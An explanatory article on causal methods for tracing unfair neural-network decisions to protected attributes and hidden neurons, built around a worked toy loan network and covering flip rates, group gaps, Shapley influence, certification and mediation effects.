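# Tracing Unfair Neural Network Outputs to Protected Attributes and Hidden Neurons by Causal Analysis

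## What does it mean to say that an attribute or a neuron caused an unfair output?

Causal analysis of unfairness in neural networks is a set of methods for finding out why a trained network treats groups of people differently. A researcher changes one fact in a person's record or one part of the network, keeps everything else the same, and measures the effect on the network's decisions. The methods draw on earlier work on discrimination by software, for example in lending and criminal sentencing, and on a mathematical theory of cause and effect that owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

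A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the entries on a loan application, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum z, often max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. The neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit past cases. Nobody writes the resulting formula by hand, so it can favour one group without anyone intending it. Networks for tabular data can be small. For example, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained networks with 124 hidden neurons to predict outcomes such as income and creditworthiness.

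A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, age or race, on which a decision should not depend. A decision can still depend on it after it is removed from the inputs, because other inputs may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about it. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not take race as an input, yet it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood qualified (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, *Fairness Testing*, 2017).

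### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented bank that decides on loans with a network of two hidden neurons. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: gender G (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), neighbourhood N (0 for poor, 1 for rich) and age A (0 for younger, 1 for older). The network computes

h1 = max(0, G + N − 1)

h2 = max(0, N + A)

score = h1 + 0.5 × h2

and the bank grants the loan if the score is at least 1. With inputs of 0 and 1 the neurons have a plain meaning. The output of h1 is 1 for a man from the rich neighbourhood and 0 for everybody else. The output of h2 is the number of advantages an applicant has out of two, a rich neighbourhood and greater age.

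Half the applicants are men. Of the men, 80% live in the rich neighbourhood; of the women, 20% do. Half of the applicants are older, whatever their gender and wherever they live. That gives eight kinds of applicant:

| Gender | Neighbourhood | Age | Share of applicants | h1 | h2 | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Poor | Younger | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Woman | Poor | Older | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
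| Woman | Rich | Younger | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Woman | Rich | Older | 5% | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Man | Poor | Younger | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Man | Poor | Older | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Man | Rich | Younger | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Man | Rich | Older | 20% | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Every man from the rich neighbourhood gets the loan, so 80% of men get it. A woman must be both from the rich neighbourhood and older, so 20% × 50% = 10% of women get it.

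### Group gap and flip rate

The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Papers usually call it the statistical parity difference and write it as |P(Y = l | F = 0) − P(Y = l | F = 1)|, where Y is the decision, l the favourable outcome and F the protected attribute. For the bank it is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. Galhotra and colleagues introduced it as the "causal discrimination score", along with Themis, a testing tool that runs a program on an input, changes the protected attribute, runs the program again and compares the results. The test doesn't require knowing which decision is right. In the loan network, gender changes the decision only for younger people from the rich neighbourhood, who get the loan if they are men but not if they are women. They make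 up 5% + 20% of applicants, so the flip rate is 25%.

The same network is therefore either very unfair or moderately unfair, depending on the measure, and either measure can miss unfairness that the other detects. Galhotra and colleagues describe a loan program that rejects some applicants because of their race and favours others for the same reason. If these cases balance, the group gap is zero even though the program discriminates all the time. They also describe a program that uses only income and savings. Its flip rate for age is zero because age is not an input, but it still lends to older people more often because they tend to have more of both.

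Galhotra and colleagues prove that if every possible input counts equally, the gap cannot exceed the flip rate. To see why, we can pair each man with the woman who is identical to him in every other respect. A pair that gets the same decision adds nothing to either measure. Every pair that gets different decisions adds to the flip rate, but in the gap, a pair that favours the man cancels one that favours the woman. With equal weight on the table's eight rows, two of the four kinds of men and one of the four kinds of women get the loan, so the gap is 0.25. Two of the eight rows flip, so the flip rate is also 0.25.

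The bank's real applicants do not come in equal numbers of each kind, and for them the gap is 0.70. Only the population differs between the two calculations; the network is the same. A gap well above the flip rate, when both are measured on the same people, is therefore a sign that the protected attribute is correlated with other inputs that affect the output.

The two measures also disagree in trained networks. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, Zhang and Sun measured a group gap of 0.151 for race but a flip rate of only 0.028. For gender on German Credit, a small set of credit records, the gap was 0.031 and the flip rate was 0.078. A developer who checked only the gap would probably have approved the German Credit network, even though changing the gender entry changed the outcome for about one person in thirteen.

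Improving one score also doesn't necessarily improve the other. Zhang and Sun applied reweighing, a technique that gives some training examples more influence than others, to ten combinations of network and protected attribute. It narrowed the gap in all ten but raised the flip rate in eight. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that both scores roughly measure a single underlying quantity called bias.

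### Observing and intervening

The group gap comes from observation, by sorting the applicants by gender and comparing the groups, while the flip rate comes from an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this old distinction with an imaginary woman, Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. But if someone intervened to decide whether she ate a banana, the probability would be 0.26 either way, because eating bananas has no effect on her migraines.

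Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(y | x = 1) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to be 1. P(y | do(x = 1)) is the probability of y when someone sets x to 1, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the variables that x affects change in response.

In the loan network, P(loan | G = 1) is 0.80, the approval rate among men. To find P(loan | do(G = 1)), we enter "man" on every form and leave neighbourhood and age as they are. The half of applicants who live in the rich neighbourhood then all get the loan, and nobody else does, so the probability is 0.50. If we enter "woman" on every form instead, only older people from the rich neighbourhood get the loan. They are a quarter of all applicants, so the probability is 0.25. Changing the gender entry therefore changes the approval rate by 0.25, whereas the observed rates for men and women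 differ by 0.70.

That second difference is an average causal effect, or ACE. For a variable x with two values and an outcome y, the definition is

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E stands for the average over the population. Here the ACE of gender equals the flip rate, but only because every flip in this network favours men. If some flips had favoured women, they would have reduced the average and still counted towards the flip rate.

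Most quantities in a network have more than two possible values, and then it is less obvious what to compare with. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, measure the effect of setting x to a value α against a baseline:

ACE of do(x = α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

Their baseline is the average of E[y | do(x = α)] over all the values x might take, weighted equally unless there is reason to think some are more likely. For gender it is (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375, so setting everyone to "man" has an effect of +0.125 and setting everyone to "woman" an effect of −0.125. These effects are half the size of the earlier figure, although the network and experiment are the same. Two published effects are therefore comparable only if they were measured from the same baseline.

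### What do(x = v) means exactly

"Setting by force" requires a model of how variables depend on one another, such as a structural causal model. In Pearl's definition, restated in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, a structural causal model has four parts: external variables, whose values come from outside the model; internal variables; a function for each internal variable that gives its value from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the external variables.

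The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates interventions with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the knob at 3, the gas level and flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant, which can change that variable's effects but not its causes. Replacing the flame's equation with "flame = 1" makes the meat come out rare but leaves the gas level at 3.

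A neural network already has this form. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state this as a proposition for networks in which information runs only from input to output. The neurons are the variables, each neuron's formula is its causal function, and the external variables are whatever in the world produced the inputs. For the bank's network, the equation h1 = max(0, G + N − 1) is one of the causal functions. The intervention do(h1 = 0) replaces it with h1 = 0 and leaves the formulas for h2 and the score unchanged. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends this analysis from inputs to hidden neurons and uses a measure of unfairness as the outcome y. Saying that a neuron causes unfairness then means that fixing its output at some value changes the amount of unfairness.

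### Why networks suit causal study

In medicine the functions are unknown, and a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, so researchers randomise large groups instead. A network's developer has neither problem, because they have every formula, can set any variable to any value, and can run the same applicant through the network twice with one entry changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that in a small network of this kind, a given input and intervention fix every activation and the final output, so randomness comes only from the choice of inputs and interventions.

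Experiments on networks therefore answer a somewhat different question from experiments in the world, where a scientist intervenes to learn whether one thing affects another at all. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on neurons merely reproduce the network's wiring, which the developer could have looked up. For example, the wiring already shows that gender is connected to h1 and h1 to the score. It doesn't show how much a connection matters for a particular outcome among particular people, which depends on the population as well as the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats the network together with a distribution of inputs as the causal model, and describes this view as standard in research on the inner workings of networks.

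*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which applies this view to language models, explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data. The bank's network could therefore be studied causally even if it contained nothing about what makes people repay loans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a component's effect has exactly one correct value once the intervention and the inputs are specified, but that a large value does not prove the mechanism is located in that component, because networks often have several routes to the same output.

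### The cause of a single decision

An average can hide a good deal about individuals. Someone whom the bank turns down wants to know what caused that decision, and for this there is a separate definition, due to Joseph Halpern and Pearl. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply it to networks. A set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

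1. The variables really had the values in question, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Changing those values, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

The bank rejects three kinds of women, and the definition gives a different answer for each. For a younger woman from the rich neighbourhood, gender alone is a cause, because a man with the same form gets the loan. Age alone is also a cause, because an older woman from the same neighbourhood gets it. For an older woman from the poor neighbourhood, the cause is neighbourhood, because an address in the rich neighbourhood would have got her the loan and changing her gender entry would not. For a younger woman from the poor neighbourhood, no single change is enough. Changing neighbourhood together with either gender or age would get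 her the loan, so her rejection also has two minimal causes, with no obvious way to choose between them. Such ties were common in the experiments of Strobel and colleagues, where 68.7% of the predictions had more than one minimal cause.

Gender alone is a cause of rejection for only one in nine of the women the bank turns down. Neighbourhood is part of the explanation for all the others.

### Where the knowledge runs out

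All these calculations change the gender entry and leave the neighbourhood entry as it was. This describes the network correctly, because no formula in it computes N from G. Applying it to the world means assuming that gender doesn't affect neighbourhood, since the network's formulas start from the entries on the application form and don't include whatever determined those entries.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues explicitly assume that inputs may share a hidden common cause but do not cause one another. In their example, someone can paint over one patch of an image without changing the neighbouring pixels. The assumption seems reasonable for pixels but less so for people's circumstances. Sun and colleagues still apply it to census and credit records, as do Zhang and Sun.

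Strobel and colleagues account for causal links between inputs. In their loan example, high expenses without a high income can produce a negative cash flow, so an explanation that changes only the cash flow misses the underlying cause. They also tested a network on a case from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main food-aid scheme in the United States. Ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model of the inputs that the researchers supplied. Their method assumes that this model is accurate, which experiments on the network alone cannot check. A wrong model would yield wrong causes with the same mathematical guarantees.

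Changing the gender entry alters a quarter of the bank's decisions, but the loan rates of men and women differ by 0.70. If the two figures can be subtracted at all, 0.45 remains to be explained. Neighbourhood is the obvious candidate, since the share of men living in the rich neighbourhood is four times the share of women. But whether its contribution counts as an effect of gender depends on why men and women live in different places, and the network's weights don't contain that information.

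The other puzzle is which neuron caused the unfairness. Only h1 takes gender as an input, so every flip must pass through it, and a developer would naturally start there. But h1 also takes neighbourhood as an input, and h2, which has no connection to gender, adds half a point to the score of everyone from the rich neighbourhood, most of whom are men.

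## How much does changing gender, age or neighbourhood change the output?

The results below come from changing one entry at a time on the bank's application forms. Each effect is the score with the entry set to 1 minus the score with it set to 0.

| Entry | Mean effect on score | Range of effects | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 25% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 75% |
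| Age | 0.5 | always 0.5 | 10% |

Gender and age have the same mean effect, but changing gender flips two and a half times as many decisions because of the approval threshold of 1. Greater age always adds half a point, which changes the decision only for women from the rich neighbourhood. Applicants from the poor neighbourhood stay below 1 even with the extra half point, and men from the rich neighbourhood are above 1 without it.

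Changing "woman" to "man" adds a full point to the score in the rich neighbourhood and nothing in the poor one. The mean effect of gender is 0.5, but no applicant's score changes by that amount. A developer who saw only the mean might conclude that every man gets a half-point bonus, but subtracting half a point from every man's score would not change any decision.

In trained networks too, the effect of one attribute can depend on another. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) examined a neural network that predicts income from US census data. The effect of age on its predictions depended strongly on marital status and much less on education.

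### Counting flips

Themis, the testing tool of Galhotra and colleagues, estimates the flip rate as follows:

1. Draw a random valid application and run the program on it.
2. Run the program on the applications that differ from it only in the protected attribute, stopping if one gets a different decision.
3. Divide the number of flips so far by the number r of applications drawn. This gives the estimated flip rate p.
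4. Stop once z × √(p(1 − p)/r) is below the chosen margin of error, where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence.

For the bank's flip rate of 25%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 500 applications.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predict income or creditworthiness, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree that its designers had tried to make fair towards women. Its group gap for gender was only 0.52%, but changing gender flipped 11.27% of its decisions, and changing race flipped 38.40%.

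Attributes can also matter much more together than separately. In another program, changing race alone flipped 0.05% of decisions, but changing both race and country of origin flipped 98.1%. This figure calls for caution because an application counts as a flip if any combination of the new values changes the decision. Adding an attribute can never lower the rate, and an attribute with dozens of values has more chances to cause a flip than one with two. Themis also needs age divided into categories, such as under and over 40, so the result for age depends on how many categories the tester chooses.

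Random testing is also a slow way to find rare flips. The datasets that Du and Chen used allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion different records. Their tool, CausalFT, estimates which other input has the strongest causal link to the protected attribute and uses this to guide the search. It improved existing test generators in 93% of 1,296 comparisons. However, the two records in a test pair may then differ in marital status as well as age, for example, so age alone may not explain a different decision. Developers also can't use a search that targets flips to estimate how common they are among real applicants.

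### Redrawing an entry at random

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace an entry with a random value instead of its opposite. They draw the new value from the population, independently of everything else in the person's record. The influence of input i on a quantity Q is then

influence of i = Q(X) − Q(X with i redrawn)

where X stands for the real records. Q can be any property of the decisions, including the group gap.

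Their example is a moving company whose hiring software uses applicants' ability to lift heavy weights. Men tend to lift more, so gender is correlated with being hired. If the software considers only lifting ability, redrawing gender doesn't change who is hired, so gender has zero influence. Redrawing lifting ability raises the number of women hired.

For the bank, let Q be the gap between men's and women's approval rates, which is 0.70. If we redraw everyone's gender entry, applicants from the rich neighbourhood have a 75% chance of a loan and applicants from elsewhere have none. Since 80% of men and 20% of women live in the rich neighbourhood, the approval rates become 60% and 15%. The gap falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so the influence of gender is 0.25. If we redraw neighbourhood instead, 50% of men and 25% of women get loans, so the gap falls to 0.25 and the influence of neighbourhood is 0.45.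 Redrawing age leaves the gap at 0.70, so age has no influence.

Neighbourhood thus accounts for the 0.45 of the gap that the gender entry does not explain. The two influences add up to the whole gap because half the applicants are men; they generally would not if the groups differed in size.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that predicted income from US census data and history of arrests from a survey of young Americans. None of the four kinds of classifier they used was a neural network, but the method could also be applied to neural networks because it only requires running a model on chosen inputs. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. With gender included, its influence on individual predictions was between 0.012 and 0.044 for income and between 0.109 and 0.149 for arrests. Without it, the influence was necessarily zero.

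When the researchers removed gender, its correlation with the predictions hardly changed. For one income classifier, it went from 0.218 to 0.215. In four of the eight comparisons, the disparity between men and women increased. A developer who looked only at correlations could not have told which classifiers used gender, and deleting the gender column would often not have helped.

The method also shows which inputs produce a gap. In one income classifier, redrawing marital status reduced the gap between men and women by 0.09, while redrawing gender reduced it by 0.07. In one arrest classifier, redrawing drug history increased the gap between racial groups by 0.08. Drug history is correlated with race, so a developer might well have removed it as a proxy and widened the gap.

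Datta and colleagues tested their measure by creating discrimination of a known size. They gave people random postcodes, then assigned the unfavourable outcome to everyone in the protected group in a certain fraction of the postcodes. The measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion to that fraction.

The numbers are less reliable when inputs are closely related, because redrawing one input independently can produce impossible records. For example, the census data include both marital status and household role, so redrawing either one can produce a husband who has never married. Redrawing household role increased the income gap by 0.09, and redrawing marital status reduced it by the same amount. I would not base a policy on either figure without checking how many impossible records contributed to it.

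### Sharing out a joint influence

Often no single change affects the output. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues examined in the census data, replacing any one input with a randomly drawn value never changed the prediction. The same is true of the younger woman from the poor neighbourhood in the bank example, but it would be absurd to say that her gender, age and neighbourhood were all irrelevant to her rejection.

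Datta and colleagues therefore redraw sets of inputs and share out the result with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It redraws the inputs one after another, credits each with what it adds, and averages over all possible orders. For this applicant, the quantity is the probability that her decision changes:

| Order of redrawing | Gender adds | Neighbourhood adds | Age adds |
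|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, neighbourhood, age | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Gender, age, neighbourhood | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood, gender, age | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neighbourhood, age, gender | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Age, gender, neighbourhood | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Age, neighbourhood, gender | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first row, redrawing the woman's gender alone doesn't change the output. Redrawing gender and neighbourhood together produces a man from the rich neighbourhood 40% of the time, and he gets the loan. Redrawing age as well is the same as picking an applicant at random, who has a 45% chance of getting a loan.

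A theorem supports this average by showing that it is the only rule under which inputs with identical effects get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and an input that contributes more to every set gets a larger share. But Datta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a way to average is partly a value judgement. Although the applicant's share for gender is 0.13, changing only her gender entry would not help her.

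Thirteen inputs can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the method uses a random sample of these orders. For three of the four classifiers, a report on one person took less than ten seconds. One report was on a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,000. The classifier predicted that he had a low income, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 do. The largest influences on the prediction were marital status, household role and education, not ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected. Another man had no history of smoking or drug use, yet a classifier predicted that he had been arrested. The largest influences on that prediction were race, year of birth and gender.

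### Age as a curve

Age has many possible values, so a single comparison can mislead. If a network favours the middle-aged over both the young and the old, comparing 25 with 65 could show no effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead calculate the average output at a series of ages and fit a polynomial to the results. They then subtract the curve's mean, which serves as the baseline, from its value at each age to get the average causal effect at that age.

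The straightforward way to get a point on the curve is to enter the same age α in every record, run the network and average the outputs. For networks with many inputs this is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) C)

Here f is the network, and μ is the average record with xᵢ set to α. ∇²f(μ) is the table of second derivatives, which describe how f curves around μ, and C is the table of covariances between inputs. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The first term is the output for an average person, and the second corrects for variation between people. On an image network with four hidden layers, a faster way to compute the formula cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

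In the bank's network, h1 equals G × N when its inputs are 0 or 1, so it is 1 only for men from the rich neighbourhood. They make up 40% of applicants, so the average of h1 when we set age should be 0.40. Using the average applicant, with G = N = 0.5, gives only 0.25. The correction adds the covariance of gender and neighbourhood, 0.15, which brings the result to 0.40.

The formula takes the means and covariances of the other inputs from the data, which is valid only if inputs do not cause one another. It also needs a smooth function, and a yes-or-no decision is not smooth. The average applicant scores 1.0 as a man and 0.5 as a woman, so the first term alone would put gender's effect on approval at 1 instead of 0.25. The formula cannot correct this error, because it calculates corrections from curvature and a sudden jump has none. The slow method is better for decisions.

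In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) object that the approximation requires access to the network's internals. Their alternative uses only inputs and outputs and can compare any two values of a continuous input. They weight the records so that the input of interest is no longer correlated with the others, then estimate how the output varies with that input. They treat an effect as zero unless it is statistically significant.

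This method borrows from medicine, where researchers often can't choose who gets a treatment. It works poorly if a proxy almost determines the attribute, because the data then contain hardly any people with the combinations of proxy and attribute that the comparison needs. A developer who can run the network on any record can create those combinations. Statistical significance is also a weak test here, because even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough records.

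### Why a gradient can miss the effect

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. It is easy to compute, but it is a poor match for gender, which switches between two values in this data. For a younger woman from the rich neighbourhood, G + N − 1 is exactly 0, which is the corner of the function max(0, z). Software usually takes the slope at that corner to be 0, so her gradient for gender is zero, even though she would get the loan if her gender entry were changed to "man".

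Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise it using the function y = ab, with a = b = 2 as the reference input. For a = 3, the method attributes about 3.5 to a when b is 5, but about 51 when b is 100. They consider this misleading because a is the same in both cases.

However, changing a does matter more when b is large, just as changing gender matters more in the rich neighbourhood. Averaging over the other inputs gives one stable number for gender but discards information about who is affected. To find the people harmed, a developer needs the effects for individuals or subgroups as well as the mean.

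### Proving that there is no effect

Tests can find flips but cannot rule them out. If 500 random applications produce no flip, Themis's formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a network with a flip rate of 0.5% would produce no flips in about 8% of such tests.

In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), Urban, Christakis and colleagues prove that changing a sensitive input does not flip the output. Their tool, Libra, works out which inputs lead to approval and which to rejection, then checks whether the two sets overlap once the sensitive input is ignored. Suppose a network rejects only people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 euros. With age ignored, requests above 10,000 euros appear in both sets, so age can change the decision. Smaller requests appear only in the approval set, so age never changes the decision for them.

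We can do this by hand for the bank's network. Applicants from the poor neighbourhood never get a loan, and older applicants from the rich one always do. This certifies that gender doesn't affect the decision in three of the four combinations of neighbourhood and age. Changing gender changes the decision only for some applicants in the fourth, younger people from the rich neighbourhood.

Larger networks are harder to analyse because each neuron of the form max(0, z) is either active or at zero, so n hidden neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, though many never occur. Libra splits the input space along the non-sensitive inputs into pieces where most neurons are always active or always at zero, then analyses each piece separately. It leaves a piece unanalysed if it is still too complicated at a chosen minimum size. In a small example with two inputs, loan amount and age, Libra found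 that age affected decisions in 21% of the input space and left another 25% unanalysed.

Urban and colleagues tested whether Libra could detect bias they had planted. They altered German credit records so that every person had duplicates who differed only in age and had the same credit rating. In a second version, they gave bad ratings to many people aged 60 or over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. For these larger loans, networks trained on the second version depended on age in a median of 23.4% of the input space. Networks trained on the first version still did so in 6.7%, even though credit ratings in that version did not depend on age.

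These percentages are shares of the space of possible applications, much of which may contain no real people. If the developer knows how common different applications are, Libra can weight the space accordingly.

The main obstacle is network size. On census data, with a limit of 13 hours, the best result covered 61% of the input space for a network with 80 hidden neurons and 24% for one with 320. With 1,280 neurons, the analysis did not finish. Narrower questions remained feasible even at that size. For single white blue-collar workers in private employment aged up to 53, Libra covered 99.9% of that part of the input space in about seven minutes.

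*FairQuant* (2024), a later work on certification, distinguishes fairness for one person from fairness across the whole input space. Fairness for one person is easy to check when the protected attribute has few values, because a developer can try them all. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that certification does not make an unfair network fairer, and proposes building a fairness guarantee into training.

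A certificate also covers only the inputs that the developer marks as sensitive, so a network that relied on a proxy for gender could still pass. To address this, Urban and colleagues let the developer mark a postcode as sensitive too, and suggest using a causal model to decide which inputs to mark.

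## What if gender acts through neighbourhood?

Suppose the bank deletes gender from its application form and trains a new network to reproduce its past decisions. Gender decided the outcome only for younger applicants from the rich neighbourhood, and four in five of those applicants were men. The most accurate rule without gender is therefore to approve everyone from the rich neighbourhood, which matches 95% of past decisions.

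The form no longer has a gender entry to change, so the flip rate for gender is zero. But the network still approves 80% of men and 20% of women, so the group gap has fallen only from 0.70 to 0.60. Changing the neighbourhood used to flip 75% of decisions and now flips all of them.

### How influence moves onto proxies

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination. In their example, some clerks set interest rates by the formula

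rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race, with higher values for white applicants. The postcode, x₂, plays no part. If a developer deletes race and fits a linear model to these decisions, the result is

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r × x₂

where r is the correlation between postcode and race. The clerks never used postcodes, but the model does, and it gives them more weight the better they indicate race.

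Their remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute included, then average its output over the values the attribute takes in the population. For the bank, this has the same effect as redrawing everyone's gender entry, which left a gap of 0.45. Deleting the entry and retraining left a gap of 0.60, so the bank would do better to collect gender data than to avoid it.

Training methods designed for fairness can also shift influence onto proxies. In one synthetic dataset, Grabowicz and colleagues included an input that had no effect on the outcome and gradually increased its correlation with the protected attribute. Methods that train under a fairness constraint gave this input more weight as the correlation grew, which let them satisfy the constraint while relying more on another input that did predict the outcome.

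The researchers found similar shifts on COMPAS, German Credit and the Adult census data. Most of the established methods narrowed the group gap more than the averaging remedy did, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of an input closely correlated with it. These experiments used logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network. The researchers also made the racial bias in COMPAS worse by removing 500 favourable outcomes for African Americans, so we can infer little about the original data from the sizes of the effects there.

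### Splitting the gap

How much of the bank's gap is an effect of gender depends on why men and women live in different places. Suppose landlords in the rich neighbourhood prefer male tenants, and nothing else connects gender with neighbourhood. Gender then affects the loan through both the gender entry on the form and the address. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In this example, the graph has an arrow from gender to neighbourhood, but the network has no such connection.

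Write Y(g, N(g′)) for the approval rate when the form gives gender as g and people live where they would live if their gender were g′. With 0 for women and 1 for men, the standard definitions are

total effect = Y(1, N(1)) − Y(0, N(0))

direct effect = Y(1, N(0)) − Y(0, N(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, N(1)) − Y(0, N(0))

The bank's network gives these approval rates:

| Gender on the form | Women's addresses (20% rich) | Men's addresses (80% rich) |
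|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10% | 40% |
| Man | 20% | 80% |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, the whole observed gap. If we hold women's addresses fixed and change the gender entry, approvals rise from 10% to 20%. Changing the addresses as well raises them to 80%. In this order, 0.10 of the gap is direct and 0.60 runs through neighbourhood. If we change the addresses first, approvals rise from 10% to 40%, and changing the gender entry then raises them to 80%, so 0.40 is direct and 0.30 runs through neighbourhood.

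Both splits are arithmetically correct. The gender entry matters only for younger people in the rich neighbourhood, who are half of its residents. So the direct effect is half the share of people living there, which is 10% with women's addresses and 40% with men's.

The two splits differ by 0.30 because gender and neighbourhood interact. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula for this term, the mediated interaction:

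Y(1, N(1)) − Y(0, N(1)) − Y(1, N(0)) + Y(0, N(0)) = 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30

The gap then consists of a direct effect of 0.10, an indirect effect of 0.30 and an interaction of 0.30. The interaction comes from younger people who would live in the rich neighbourhood only if they were men. The network approves their loans only if they live in that neighbourhood and are entered as male. As women they meet neither condition, and changing only one would not get them the loan.

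In extreme cases, the interaction accounts for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

Grabowicz and colleagues object that the choice of reference group is arbitrary, so they average the direct effect over everyone's actual circumstances. Half of the bank's applicants live in the rich neighbourhood, so this gives 0.25, the same figure as changing the entry on every form. The average has the advantage that it doesn't depend on why men and women live where they do, but this also means it can't answer the neighbourhood question.

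### When the arrow is missing

Now suppose landlords treat everyone alike, and the bank advertises mainly to men in the rich neighbourhood and to women in the poor one. The applicants, the network and all its decisions could be the same as before. But gender no longer affects anyone's address, so its total effect is only 0.25. The other 0.45 is spurious, meaning it comes from an association between gender and neighbourhood that gender did not cause.

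Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use a general template that sorts the inputs into mediators, which the protected attribute may affect, and confounders, which it does not affect but may be associated with. They give postcodes as an example of a confounder, which would be a poor choice wherever people's race or gender limits where they can live. Their earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) argues that purely statistical measures could not distinguish these mechanisms even with unlimited data. The information has to come from people who know how the housing market works.

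### The same person with a different gender

Counterfactual fairness is a condition on individuals rather than on group averages. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as counterfactually fair if its output would stay the same when the protected attribute changes and all independent background factors stay constant. Unlike in the flip test, the applicant's address also changes if a different gender would have led to a different address.

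A causal graph is not enough to work out how many of the bank's decisions would change if applicants' gender changed. Landlords might rank everyone by wealth and require more wealth from women. The richest 20% of people would then live in the rich neighbourhood whatever their gender, the next 60% would live there only if they were men, and the rest would never live there. Changing gender would alter 70% of the decisions. But the 20% who would live there as women might instead be exactly the people who would not live there as men. In that case 90% of the decisions would change, a few of them in favour of women. Both cases have the same causal graph and produce the same eight kinds of applicant in the same proportions.

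The network trained without gender also fails this test. Under the first story, changing gender would alter 60% of its decisions, even though its flip rate is zero.

Sometimes only part of an indirect effect seems objectionable. A path-specific effect is the part that travels along chosen arrows while the other arrows carry the values they would have had without the change. If gender also affected income, and income affected the loan, a developer could measure the effect through neighbourhood separately from the effect through income. The table lists what each quantity requires besides the network and a sample of applicants.

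| Quantity | What changes | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The gender entry | Nothing more |
| Total effect | Gender and everything it affects | Which inputs gender affects, with no unrecorded common causes |
| Direct and indirect effects | The gender entry or the mediators | The same, and which reference group to use |
| Path-specific effect | Values along chosen arrows | The arrows between the mediators too |
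| Counterfactual fairness | One person's gender and its consequences | How that person's other inputs would have changed |

### Measured effects and masked disparity

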